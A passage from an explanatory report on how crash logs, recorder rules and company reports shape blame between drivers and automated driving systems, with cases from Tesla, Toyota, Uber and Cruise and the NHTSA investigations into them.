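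A laboratory also examined the steering wheel and recovered data from the car's damaged event data recorder. By October, the NTSB had reported that both front seats had been occupied, that an impact had bent the steering wheel, and that the car had reached 67 mph. The recorder showed a fastened seat belt and accelerator movements consistent with a driver's foot, according to CBS News' *NTSB solves mystery of deadly Tesla crash*. The investigators concluded that the driver survived the impact and then moved to the back seat.

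Tests also counted against the possibility that cruise control had been on without Autosteer. According to Electrek, cruise control would not take the car above about 30 mph on that street, and it accelerated more slowly than the recorder showed. The NTSB named the driver's speed and loss of control, due to alcohol and two sedating antihistamines, as the probable cause.

The police correctly observed where the bodies were after the fire, but drew the wrong conclusion because they assumed that nobody had moved. The correction is convincing because a home camera, a bent piece of metal and an electronic recorder independently showed that someone was in the driver's seat, and only the last of these was a record made by the car.

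### The house in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street at high speed in Katy, a suburb of Houston, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, who was 76. The driver was the first to implicate the car, telling the sheriff's office that he had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system.

Three days later, the head of Tesla's AI work, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on social media that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top auto regulator opens special probe*. He put the speed at 73 mph and said the driver had kept pressing the pedal after the crash. The sheriff's investigators downloaded the car's crash data, and prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter in early July.

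The NTSB published its preliminary findings on 15 July. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (NTSB, 2026) states that the driver had engaged the system and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The driver was therefore right that the system was on, and the company was right that he was overriding it.

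These findings answer some questions about the crash and leave others open.

| Question | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Had the driver engaged the system? | Driver's statement; NTSB's preliminary report | Yes |
| Did someone override it? | Electronic data from the car | Yes, with the accelerator at 100% |
| Did the driver brake? | Court records | No |
| Was the driver conscious? | He says that he "passed out"; medical tests found no cause | Not established |
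| Did he mean to press the accelerator? | No direct evidence | Not established |
| Should the car have limited its speed or reacted to the driver's condition? | Avila's family alleges a defective design | Not established |

The court records in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) contain evidence for several explanations of why the driver pressed the accelerator. He said he passed out. Tests for a seizure, stroke or heart attack were negative, and he had no alcohol or street drugs in his system. These results weaken his account but do not rule it out, because people can faint or fall asleep without leaving anything for a later test to find. Investigators also found searches on his phone for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid". Impatience might explain why he pressed the accelerator, but not why he held it down for six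 seconds and drove into a house without trying to brake or turn away. He may also have mistaken the accelerator for the brake.

Press coverage of the correction went further than the evidence. The headline of *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) says investigators found that a human had been steering. The NTSB's preliminary report says the driver overrode the system with the accelerator, but it does not state who or what was steering or determine the probable cause.

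Security camera footage confirms the car's path in Katy, but no outside camera could film the driver's foot, so the central finding that the driver pressed the accelerator depends on data from the car. There is no sign that those data are wrong, but the override in Katy has less independent support than the finding that the driver's seat was occupied in Spring. Even a confirmed override would not settle every question about the manufacturer's responsibility, since the driver in the Key Largo crash had also pressed the accelerator and the jury still assigned Tesla part of the fault.

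### Sudden acceleration

In the 1980s, long before cars could steer themselves, hundreds of Audi 5000 owners blamed the car for surging forward while they were pressing the brake. NHTSA concluded in 1989 that most such incidents, in Audis and other cars, happened because drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake. A driver who makes this error feels the car speed up, believes the brake has failed, and presses harder. The driver then sincerely reports that the brake did not work, and may still believe it years later in court.

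The Toyota inquiry of 2010 and 2011 tested this explanation against far more complaints and a more computerised car. Public concern had grown after a Toyota-made Lexus crashed near San Diego in August 2009, killing four people. One of them had called the emergency services to say that the car would not stop. Its accelerator had caught on a floor mat. Toyota recalled millions of vehicles because of floor mats and sticking pedals, but many people also suspected a fault in the electronic throttle.

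NHTSA asked NASA engineers to examine Toyota's electronics. After ten months, they reported finding no electronic fault that could open the throttle wide enough to cause the high-speed incidents. NHTSA also read the event data recorders of 58 crashed Toyotas whose drivers had reported sudden acceleration. In most of these crashes, the driver had not pressed the brake or had pressed it only at the last moment.

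This evidence clears the electronics in most of the crashes examined, but not Toyota, whose floor mats and sticking pedals were real defects. In 2014 the company agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation into misleading statements about them. NASA's engineers also cautioned that failing to find an electronic fault did not prove that none could occur. In 2013, an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after a software expert testified that flaws in the throttle code could have caused it. The two conclusions do not directly contradict each other, because the jury was judging one crash on the balance of probabilities, while the engineers were looking for a fault that would explain many.

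The inquiry shows why investigators should ask about each kind of machine failure separately. A trapped pedal made the car accelerate in San Diego, but many other drivers had apparently pressed the wrong pedal. A single verdict on whether Toyotas accelerated by themselves would have been wrong about some of these cases.

### How often official reports name a human cause

All these cases are famous, several of them because the first account turned out to be wrong. Few people write about cases in which police correctly identify a drunk driver on the first night or a driver correctly reports a software fault. The famous cases show that people and machines have both been wrongly blamed, but they cannot show which mistake is more common or how often first accounts are wrong.

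Counts across many investigations show how often accidents are attributed to people, but not how often the first attribution was wrong. Richard Holden's *People or Systems?* (2009) examined the causes that the NTSB gave for major American airline accidents over several years. In almost all of them the NTSB cited people's actions, and in most it cited nothing else. For road crashes, NTSB Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote in his statement on the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe that driver error typically plays a part in more than 90%. An NHTSA analysis of 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007 put the figure at 94%.

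The NHTSA analysis recorded the "critical reason" for each crash, defined as the last failure in the chain of events that led to it. The agency warned readers not to treat this as the cause or as a finding of fault, so these figures do not show that people deserve 90% of the blame. When a person and an automated system share control, the last failure will usually be human, however badly the system performed, because designers make the person the final safeguard. The Tempe car had missed several chances to predict Herzberg's path before Vasquez looked up, but her failure to brake still came near the end of the chain.

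High counts of human error also cannot show that investigators were mistaken. People may contribute to nearly every accident, since they fly, maintain, design and supervise the machines. As with errors in logs, measuring misplaced blame would require an unselected set of accidents. A researcher could then compare the first public account of each accident with the final evidence, perhaps starting with NHTSA's special investigations of Tesla crashes. Condon counts 46 over the past decade that concern the company's self-driving or driver-assistance technology.

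The NTSB's official position is that naming a human act does not blame anyone. The Tempe report partly supports this, because it explains Vasquez's distraction as a predictable result of how Uber ran its tests, and most of its recommendations concern regulators and the company. But the report still listed her distraction as the "probable cause" and Uber's failings as "contributing" factors, and NHPR's account of the guilty plea turned this into a finding that her failure was the "main cause".

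The NTSB report cannot have caused the first decisions about blame, because the police chief spoke within days of the crash and the prosecutor cleared Uber in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings. Elish suggests that the speed of such judgements matters. She contrasts her cases with the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, which became public nearly two years after the first one. By then, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, so an early story about careless technicians had little chance to spread.

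Investigators could also change how they describe human error. Jerome Lederer, a leading figure in aviation safety, argued in 1974 that "pilot error" does not explain why an accident happened. He proposed categories that include the reason for the error, such as error induced by the design of the aircraft or error due to ignorance. Under such a scheme, investigators would have to distinguish a pilot misled by a stall warning from one who ignored it.

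## How an accurate log can still favour the machine

A log can be accurate in every entry and still give a lopsided account of a crash. Engineers decide in advance what triggers a recorder to save data, which signals it keeps and how often it reads them. The manufacturer also decides what data the car sends to the company, what it deletes and who has the tools to decode the rest. These choices can preserve evidence of what the driver did and lose evidence of what the machine did, although some have the opposite effect.

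### What makes a recorder save a crash

An event data recorder constantly overwrites a short stretch of data and saves it only when triggered. Under the US rule, this happens when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (about 5 mph) within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or similar device fires.

These triggers suit collisions with cars and walls, but a pedestrian is too light to slow a car much. Suppose a 1,800 kg car hits an 80 kg man at 40 mph and carries him along. By conservation of momentum, its speed just after the impact is 40 × 1,800/1,880, or 38.3 mph. The loss of 1.7 mph is about a third of the threshold. In the invented crash at dusk, the recorder may therefore have saved nothing, unless the maker had chosen a more sensitive trigger. If it saved nothing, investigators would have to rely on the maker's own log, the driver's memory and any video.

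### Which signals it keeps

For the period before a crash, the US rule requires a record of the car's speed, the position of the throttle or accelerator pedal, and whether the brake was on. It does not require a record of whether a driver-assistance system was on or what its cameras had detected. A complete and accurate recording of the invented crash would show a car that held its speed and a driver who did not brake. It would not show that the system failed to brake, because nothing in the file would indicate that a system was driving.

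The Tempe investigation could have favoured the machine if Uber's test car had not also logged how its software classified Elaine Herzberg. With only speed, throttle and brake data, investigators would have seen little more than a safety driver who reacted too late.

The signals a recorder does keep are easy to over-interpret. A pedal sensor reading of 100% means that the pedal was fully down. The floor mat that trapped the accelerator of the Lexus near San Diego could have produced the same reading as a foot. Even if a foot was on the pedal, the reading does not show why, so the data from Katy can confirm an override but not explain it.

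Teslas also logged whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, which the car inferred from the force on it. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), by the regulator NHTSA, examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using the Autopilot system had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. It had detailed data for 11. All 11 cars had logged hands on the wheel before the impact, yet none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before it.

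NHTSA took the "hands on wheel" entries to suggest that drivers were complying with Tesla's attention checks, which therefore did not ensure attention. In nine of the 11 crashes, the car gave no attention alert until the last minute before the collision, and in four of those it gave none at all during the final stretch of Autopilot use. A reader of one such log might still take "hands on wheel" to mean that the driver was alert and in charge, and so entirely to blame.

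### How often it reads them

Most US recorders need to cover only the last five seconds before a crash, at two readings a second. A car travelling at 40 mph covers about 29 feet between readings. If a driver taps the brake for three-tenths of a second, the tap can fall between two readings. The recorder will then accurately list the brake as off both times, which would count against the driver.

A maker's own log can contain far more, but it may not record every signal at the same rate. Suppose the car in the invented crash stores the steering angle 100 times a second and its list of detected objects once a second. Investigators could time the driver's turn of the wheel to a hundredth of a second, but the first detection of the pedestrian only to within a second, which is a quarter of the time he was in view. The report would give a precise figure for the driver's delay and a vague one for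 the system's, and the precise figure would be easier to quote in court.

### When the system switches off before impact

In the 16 crashes with emergency and maintenance vehicles, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact, on average. A log can therefore correctly list the system as "off" at impact even if it was driving until just before the crash. Some people suspect that Tesla designed the system to switch off so that the company could blame the driver.

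The average does not show intent. A driver who brakes or jerks the wheel at the last moment switches the system off, as in the invented crash. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, intervened in about half of the 16 crashes. Engineers may also have good reason to make a system hand back control when it can no longer handle the situation, even if the handover comes too late to help. Evidence of intent would have to come from other sources, such as design documents, or code that switched the system off before a collision for no safety purpose.

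The switch-off came too late to excuse the system, whatever the reason for it. Where video was available, the driver could have seen the emergency scene for an average of eight seconds before impact, so most of the time for avoiding the crash had passed by the last second.

Whether the system was on at impact matters most when someone counts crashes. In a hypothetical set of 100 crashes, the system was on at impact in 40. It disengaged less than a second before impact in 35, between one and five seconds before in 10, and between five and 30 seconds before in 15. Counting only crashes with the system on at impact gives 40. Tesla's published safety statistics have used a five-second window, which would give 85. The 30-second window in NHTSA's crash-reporting order would give all 100.

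The choice also affects comparisons with ordinary driving, because any crash removed from one count is added to the other. Suppose the same cars had another 200 crashes in which the system had been off for more than 30 seconds, and drove equal distances with the system on and off.

| A crash counts as the system's if it was on | Crashes with the system | Crashes without it | Crashes without it for each crash with it |
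|---|---|---|---|
| At impact | 40 | 260 | 6.5 |
| In the last 5 seconds | 85 | 215 | 2.5 |
| In the last 30 seconds | 100 | 200 | 2.0 |

Counting only crashes in which the system was on at impact makes it look more than three times as good as the 30-second rule does, even though both counts use the same accurate logs. Tesla's five-second window would include crashes like most of the 16 that NHTSA examined, which is another reason to doubt that the late switch-offs were meant to improve Tesla's statistics.

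A long window also brings in irrelevant crashes. A driver might switch the system off before a motorway exit, drive unaided for 25 seconds and then run into a queue of traffic. The 30-second rule makes sense for collecting cases for closer review, but it does not show that the system caused any of them.

### Overrides that the driver did not notice

A log may correctly record that the driver overrode the system even though the driver was unaware of doing so. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 55 crashes in which the driver seemed to have switched off Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, by accident. A firm enough push on the wheel turned off Autosteer but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered it, then drifted out of its lane. In 43 of the 55 cases, the crash came less than five seconds after the override.

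Tesla uses the name Autopilot only when automated steering and speed control are both on. "Autopilot off, driver override" would therefore be a correct description of these crashes, even though the car was still controlling its speed and the driver may have thought it was steering too. NHTSA considered the drivers' inattention, combined with the system's design, to be the key contributor. An investigator who looked no further than the word "override" would miss the role of the design.

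### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

These 55 crashes came from a larger investigation of Autopilot, which NHTSA opened in 2021 and closed in April 2024. The agency reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. According to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), it set aside 489 of them for reasons such as insufficient data, another vehicle's fault or evidence that Autopilot had not been on. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In another 111, including these 55, the driver overrode the system without noticing, and in 145 the car lost grip on a surface such as a wet road.

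For 109 of the frontal crashes, the agency could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time that the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, a five-second recording would have missed the moment the hazard came into view. Investigators needed the car's video and fuller logs to establish how much time the driver and the system each had to respond.

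NHTSA also examined the drivers' responses in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver either did not brake or braked less than one second before the crash. In 78%, the driver either did not steer away or did so in the last second.

Nobody files a crash report when a driver notices the system's mistake and brakes in time, so these figures include the failures of human supervision but not its successes. Read alone, they seem to put the blame squarely on the drivers, but they cannot show how often drivers rescued the system. The frontal group was also selective in another way, because NHTSA describes it as crashes that an attentive driver had time to avoid or make less severe.

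NHTSA faulted the design as well as the drivers. Many drivers had met Tesla's test of engagement before they crashed, so the test was too weak for a system that needed constant supervision. Autopilot also resisted a driver's attempts to steer and switched Autosteer off if the driver persisted. The other companies' systems that NHTSA tested paused lane-centring while the driver steered and then resumed it. NHTSA thought Tesla's approach could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" could lead them to expect too much of the system.

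According to the 2022 document, a system may be defective even when drivers are at fault for misusing it, if the company can foresee that misuse from the design. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings and controls, and accepted in its recall filing that the existing controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA then opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

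Part of this evidence came from Tesla. The agency analysed video, recorder data and logs in detail for 446 crashes up to August 2022. For the 510 later crashes, it relied mainly on Tesla's written narratives and had video and logs for only some. Its conclusions were similar for both groups, which offers some reassurance that the narratives were reliable. But the agency classed 131 of the 956 crashes as indeterminate.

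### What reaches the maker, and who can read it

After a crash, a Tesla sends the company data such as whether Autopilot was on, whether the driver turned the wheel and whether the brakes were in use. The engineer Philip Koopman, in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), compares the data to a massive spreadsheet. The car can send it only if it has a mobile signal and the crash has not damaged its antenna.

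Tesla also receives crash data mostly from crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a device that raises the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. According to NHTSA, only 18% of police-reported crashes set off an airbag. The agency found crashes with Autopilot on that the car had never reported to Tesla. A company could therefore search its own servers and truthfully report that it had no record of a crash its system had helped to cause.

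These gaps can also work against Tesla. Most of the other makers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes, so Tesla may learn of crashes that a competitor would miss. A simple count of reports could therefore make the company with better data look more dangerous. For this reason, the agency did not base its findings on such a comparison, but it also concluded that Tesla's data collection did not fully explain why its crash reports differed from its competitors'.

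The car holds a second copy of much of the data. Koopman describes a small memory card behind the dashboard that can contain records going back to the day of purchase, in a proprietary format that is "super painful" to extract. The US recorder rule requires makers to ensure that a tool for reading the event data recorder is commercially available, but it doesn't cover a maker's own log. An owner who can't read the card has to ask the company, which may be the opposing party, or hire one of the few outsiders who can. The card can also be lost. Mike Nelson, a lawyer who works with Tesla crash data, recalls cases in which an insurer sold the wreck and its parts ended up all over North America.

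### The missing snapshot at Key Largo

All of these problems arose in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The impact killed her and severely injured him.

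*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes what normally happens to the data after such a crash.

1. The car's computer packs the relevant data into a single file, called a snapshot.
2. The car compresses the snapshot and sends it to Tesla over the air.
3. Tesla's system unpacks the file and spreads its contents across the company's servers. It indexes them under one identifier for the Autopilot computer and another for the trip.
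4. Staff can then use the data to make an "augmented video", which shows what the car detected and what it planned to do.

The car at Key Largo sent its snapshot within moments of the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's headquarters sent back an automatic confirmation, after which the car marked its own copy for deletion. This was standard practice. The contents of a file marked for deletion remain until other data overwrites them.

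About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre for a meeting that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. One was the unit behind the centre screen, and the other was the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. A technician copied some data to the investigator's memory stick but told him it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence inconsistent with it. Whether he did matters because starting the computer can set off automatic updates, which might overwrite a deleted file.

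Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla, and in May 2023 they began asking for the crash data and an augmented video. Tesla found footage from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs. The snapshot was the part of the record most likely to show how well the machine had performed. Tesla said it had searched for the snapshot under both identifiers, found nothing and concluded that the car had never sent it.

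In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol. That October, a hacker known online as greentheonly examined a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. Within minutes, he found key data that the car had marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then acknowledged that it had held the data all along.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. They asked the judge to rule in their favour without a trial or to accept as established that Autopilot was dangerously defective. Tesla called its failure to produce the snapshot a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had meant to avoid producing the data, and was not persuaded that it had deliberately tried to destroy evidence. But she found a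 "negligent failure" to locate and produce the data in time, and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' related legal and expert costs.

It is still not clear what happened to the copy on Tesla's servers. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it from the central database. That testimony is hard to reconcile with Tesla's statement that the data had been on its servers throughout.

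At the trial, both sides claimed that the recovered data helped them. In the augmented video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through the parked Tahoe. Tesla's lawyer argued that the video showed how much time McGee would have had to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that it showed the car failing to warn its driver that the road was ending.

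The distances partly support each argument. At 62 mph, a car covers about 91 feet a second, so the car detected the vehicle about 1.9 seconds before impact and the pedestrian about 1.3 seconds before. The plaintiffs also said that the log data would show the radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, or about 3.9 seconds before impact. In the research that Avery reviewed, distracted drivers needed more than five seconds to regain proper control, so even a warning at 350 feet might have come too late for McGee to avoid the crash entirely. The stop sign, the flashing light and the reflectors at the end of the road would have given an attentive driver earlier warning. But a warning from the car or automatic braking might still have reduced its speed. The snapshot can't establish whether a 2019 car should have had these functions, because that depends on design standards.

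McGee's foot was also on the accelerator. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that this had overridden the car's cruise control and that no car then on the market would have prevented the crash. This argument is stronger than "the system was off" because it explains how the driver's action affected the car. But it does not address the plaintiffs' complaint that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was unsuited to and did too little to keep them watching.

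In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The company's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued in its motion that the dispute over the data had no bearing on whether the car was defective and had turned the jury against the company. Koopman and Nelson, neither of whom took part in the case, instead pointed to weak driver monitoring, the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads and Tesla's marketing. The verdict form gives only a single percentage, so nobody can tell how much each of these factors influenced the jury. If Tesla is right about the effect of the dispute, its failure to find the record hurt its own defence.

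Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that also filed a brief against the verdict, lists the appeal as pending (*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026).

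Outsiders may find it harder to recover such data in future. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data if the same crash happened today.

### What the recorder rules leave out

US regulators have approved longer, 20-second recordings, which would fill some of these gaps by capturing about 200 readings of each signal instead of about ten. NHTSA (2024) gave most makers until September 2027 to comply. NHTSA (2025) reports that two industry bodies and FCA US, a Stellantis subsidiary, asked the agency to reconsider. In May 2026, NHTSA replaced the deadline with a four-year phase-in that begins in September 2028.

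In many of the frontal Autopilot crashes, a 20-second recording would have included the moment the hazard appeared. It would also be much less likely to miss a tap on the brake. But it would still mainly show the car's motion and the driver's use of the controls, only in more detail. Unless makers also recorded when the system was on and what it had detected, the longer recording could strengthen the evidence about the driver without adding any about the machine.

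United Nations rules deal more directly with who was driving. Regulation 157, which covers cars that can keep their lane without constant supervision, requires a separate data store for automated driving. The store logs each time the system switches on or off, the reason for a switch-off, each request for the driver to take over and each emergency manoeuvre. An investigator could use it to tell whether the driver ended automated control by braking, steering or pressing a button.

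The entries in this store are timed in whole seconds, with a permitted error of one second either way. If the system disengages 1.2 seconds before impact, that error is almost as long as the interval investigators want to measure, although the order of the entries would still show that the system stopped first. The required entries also do not include what the sensors detected or why the software chose a particular path. The regulation would not apply to the car in the invented crash, because its driver had to supervise it throughout.

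## What companies report about their own systems

In the invented crash at dusk, the car hit a pedestrian, so its maker would have to report the crash to NHTSA. Anyone could then look up the city, the month and the car's speed, and see that the system had been engaged. The maker could ask NHTSA to withhold the maker's description of what happened.

Company staff write these reports after the event, when they know what the company could lose, whereas a log records events as they occur. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours of staff time: one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager.

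### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA first issued its reporting order in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and requires much more reporting for automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) than for Level 2 systems.

| Outcome of the crash | Level 2 system | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
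| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | Within 5 days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash, not from the crash. A news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company has not verified it. A company that files a late, incomplete or untruthful report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

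Before the 2025 amendment, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and send an update within ten days. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. The amendment also ended reports of Level 2 crashes in which a tow-away was the only serious consequence.

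In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged, and it plans to make it a permanent regulation. The agency rejected requests for independent verification of the companies' reports, arguing that this would delay the reports and add to the companies' work. It does compare the reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, and it can open an investigation if it wants more information.

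### California's reports and medical devices

California separately requires companies testing automated vehicles on public roads to report any collision that causes injury or property damage, however slight, within ten days, under testing rules from 2014. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) publishes the reports, including the company's description of the collision. The rules don't cover Level 2 cars, so the car in the invented crash would not appear in these reports.

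Makers of medical devices, including surgical robots, must generally report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one. A report is not an admission that the device was the cause. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) counted 10,624 reports involving surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. About three-quarters described malfunctions, and 144 described deaths. Makers therefore report many faults in their own machines, but the reports cannot show how many events went unreported.

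### The pedestrian under the Cruise taxi

The best-documented case of a misleading company account began in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street, then drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and made the taxi pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

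Cruise's first public statements described the hit-and-run driver and the taxi's hard braking but not the dragging. The video it showed reporters also ended before the dragging. Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company did not correct its public account. Its statements were true, and the other driver had started the accident, but they left out the part for which Cruise's own software was most clearly responsible.

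Regulators and Cruise disagreed about what the company had shown them. The California DMV said that the video it saw on 3 October stopped before the taxi pulled over. It said it learned of the pullover from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. Its written reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct. The firm reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials on 3 October. Staff had tried to play the full video at those meetings, relying on it to show what happened, but poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. The firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention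 to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

| Authority | Action against Cruise |
|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended its driverless permits in October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty in 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 fine in November 2024, under an agreement to defer prosecution |

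In its agreement with the Department of Justice, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with a charitable reading of the conclusion reached by the law firm, which Cruise had chosen and paid. Still, the firm's review contains the most damaging fact, the number of employees who knew. Investigators can see that the account favoured the machine without settling the question of intent. An official who relied only on the written report would have thought that the taxi's part in the accident ended when it stopped.

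### Late reports from Tesla

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had filed months late. Most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla being notified of the crash, according to NHTSA (2025). Tesla sent many of them in a single batch and attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

In September 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, that listed 123 reports and asked when the company had first learned of each crash. For some of them, Tesla had given its source as "Internal Data Process Review". NHTSA asked what employees had done to find these crashes and when the first employee heard of them. The timing matters because a report filed six months after a crash is late only if Tesla had notice of the crash earlier.

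NHTSA had also received information about customer claims involving crashes with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving engaged, and in the letter it asked Tesla to list any that were missing from the company's reports. Tesla's answers were due in November 2025, and by late 2026 there was no public sign that the inquiry had closed.

If cars lose their connection more often in severe crashes, the reports that arrive on time will make the automated system look safer than it is. A data fault that affected all kinds of crash equally could delay reports without creating this bias. NHTSA's questions about the source of each report could help to show which is happening. Delays can also hinder the investigation of an individual crash, because by the time the agency hears of it, the owner may have scrapped the car and shops may have erased their security footage.

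### Withheld narratives

NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items in a report: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the company's narrative of the crash. A company must mark the specific words it wants to withhold and justify the claim. Redactions hide those words from the public and outside researchers, but NHTSA still receives the full text.

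Lambert (2026) calculates in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla has withheld 99.9% of its narratives for driver-assistance crashes, whereas GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota have withheld almost none. Tesla files about 85% of the industry's reports on such systems. Lambert acknowledges that this share does not show that Tesla's system is more dangerous, because Tesla owners probably drive the most miles with driver assistance on.

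Lambert has tried to work out what happened by matching the remaining public fields to fatal crashes in the local news. The method is to convert the report's timestamp to local time, compare it with the time the police gave, and check the city, the vehicle and the outcome. Journalists continued to find such cases in the autumn of 2026:

- Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two crashes in which Teslas had been stationary in live traffic lanes.
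- Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reports on a car that crossed the central strip of a highway and killed a man.
- Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report that the investigation had identified three further crashes by November.

These matches show that a crash belongs in the federal data, but not what caused it. The order's 30-second window counts even a failed attempt to switch the system on, so readers cannot tell from the word "engaged" whether the software steered across the median or the driver had taken over. The missing narrative might clarify this, although it would be Tesla's own account.

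In June 2026, two US senators asked NHTSA why it allowed these redactions. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), also drew on a Reuters investigation to criticise Tesla's safety statistics. Tesla had compared crashes in its own fleet that set off an airbag with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, which include many milder crashes, so even an average car would look safe. It had also compared its fairly new cars with the whole national fleet, which is much older and has fewer modern safety features.

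### What Tesla's robotaxi narratives contained

Tesla had also withheld the narratives for its robotaxis, which it reports as automated driving systems. In May 2026 it released all 17, covering crashes in Austin, Texas, between July 2025 and March 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* summarises each one. The crashes fall into four groups.

| What happened, according to Tesla | Crashes |
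|---|---|
| Another road user ran into the robotaxi | 8 |
| The robotaxi hit an object or a parked vehicle under automated control | 6 |
| A remote human operator drove it into an object | 2 |
| A dog ran into it | 1 |

Tesla had therefore withheld several accounts that helped its case, which is a reason not to treat withholding as a sign of guilt. Tesla had argued that competitors could use the information to judge its progress, and a company with that worry might withhold both favourable and unfavourable accounts.

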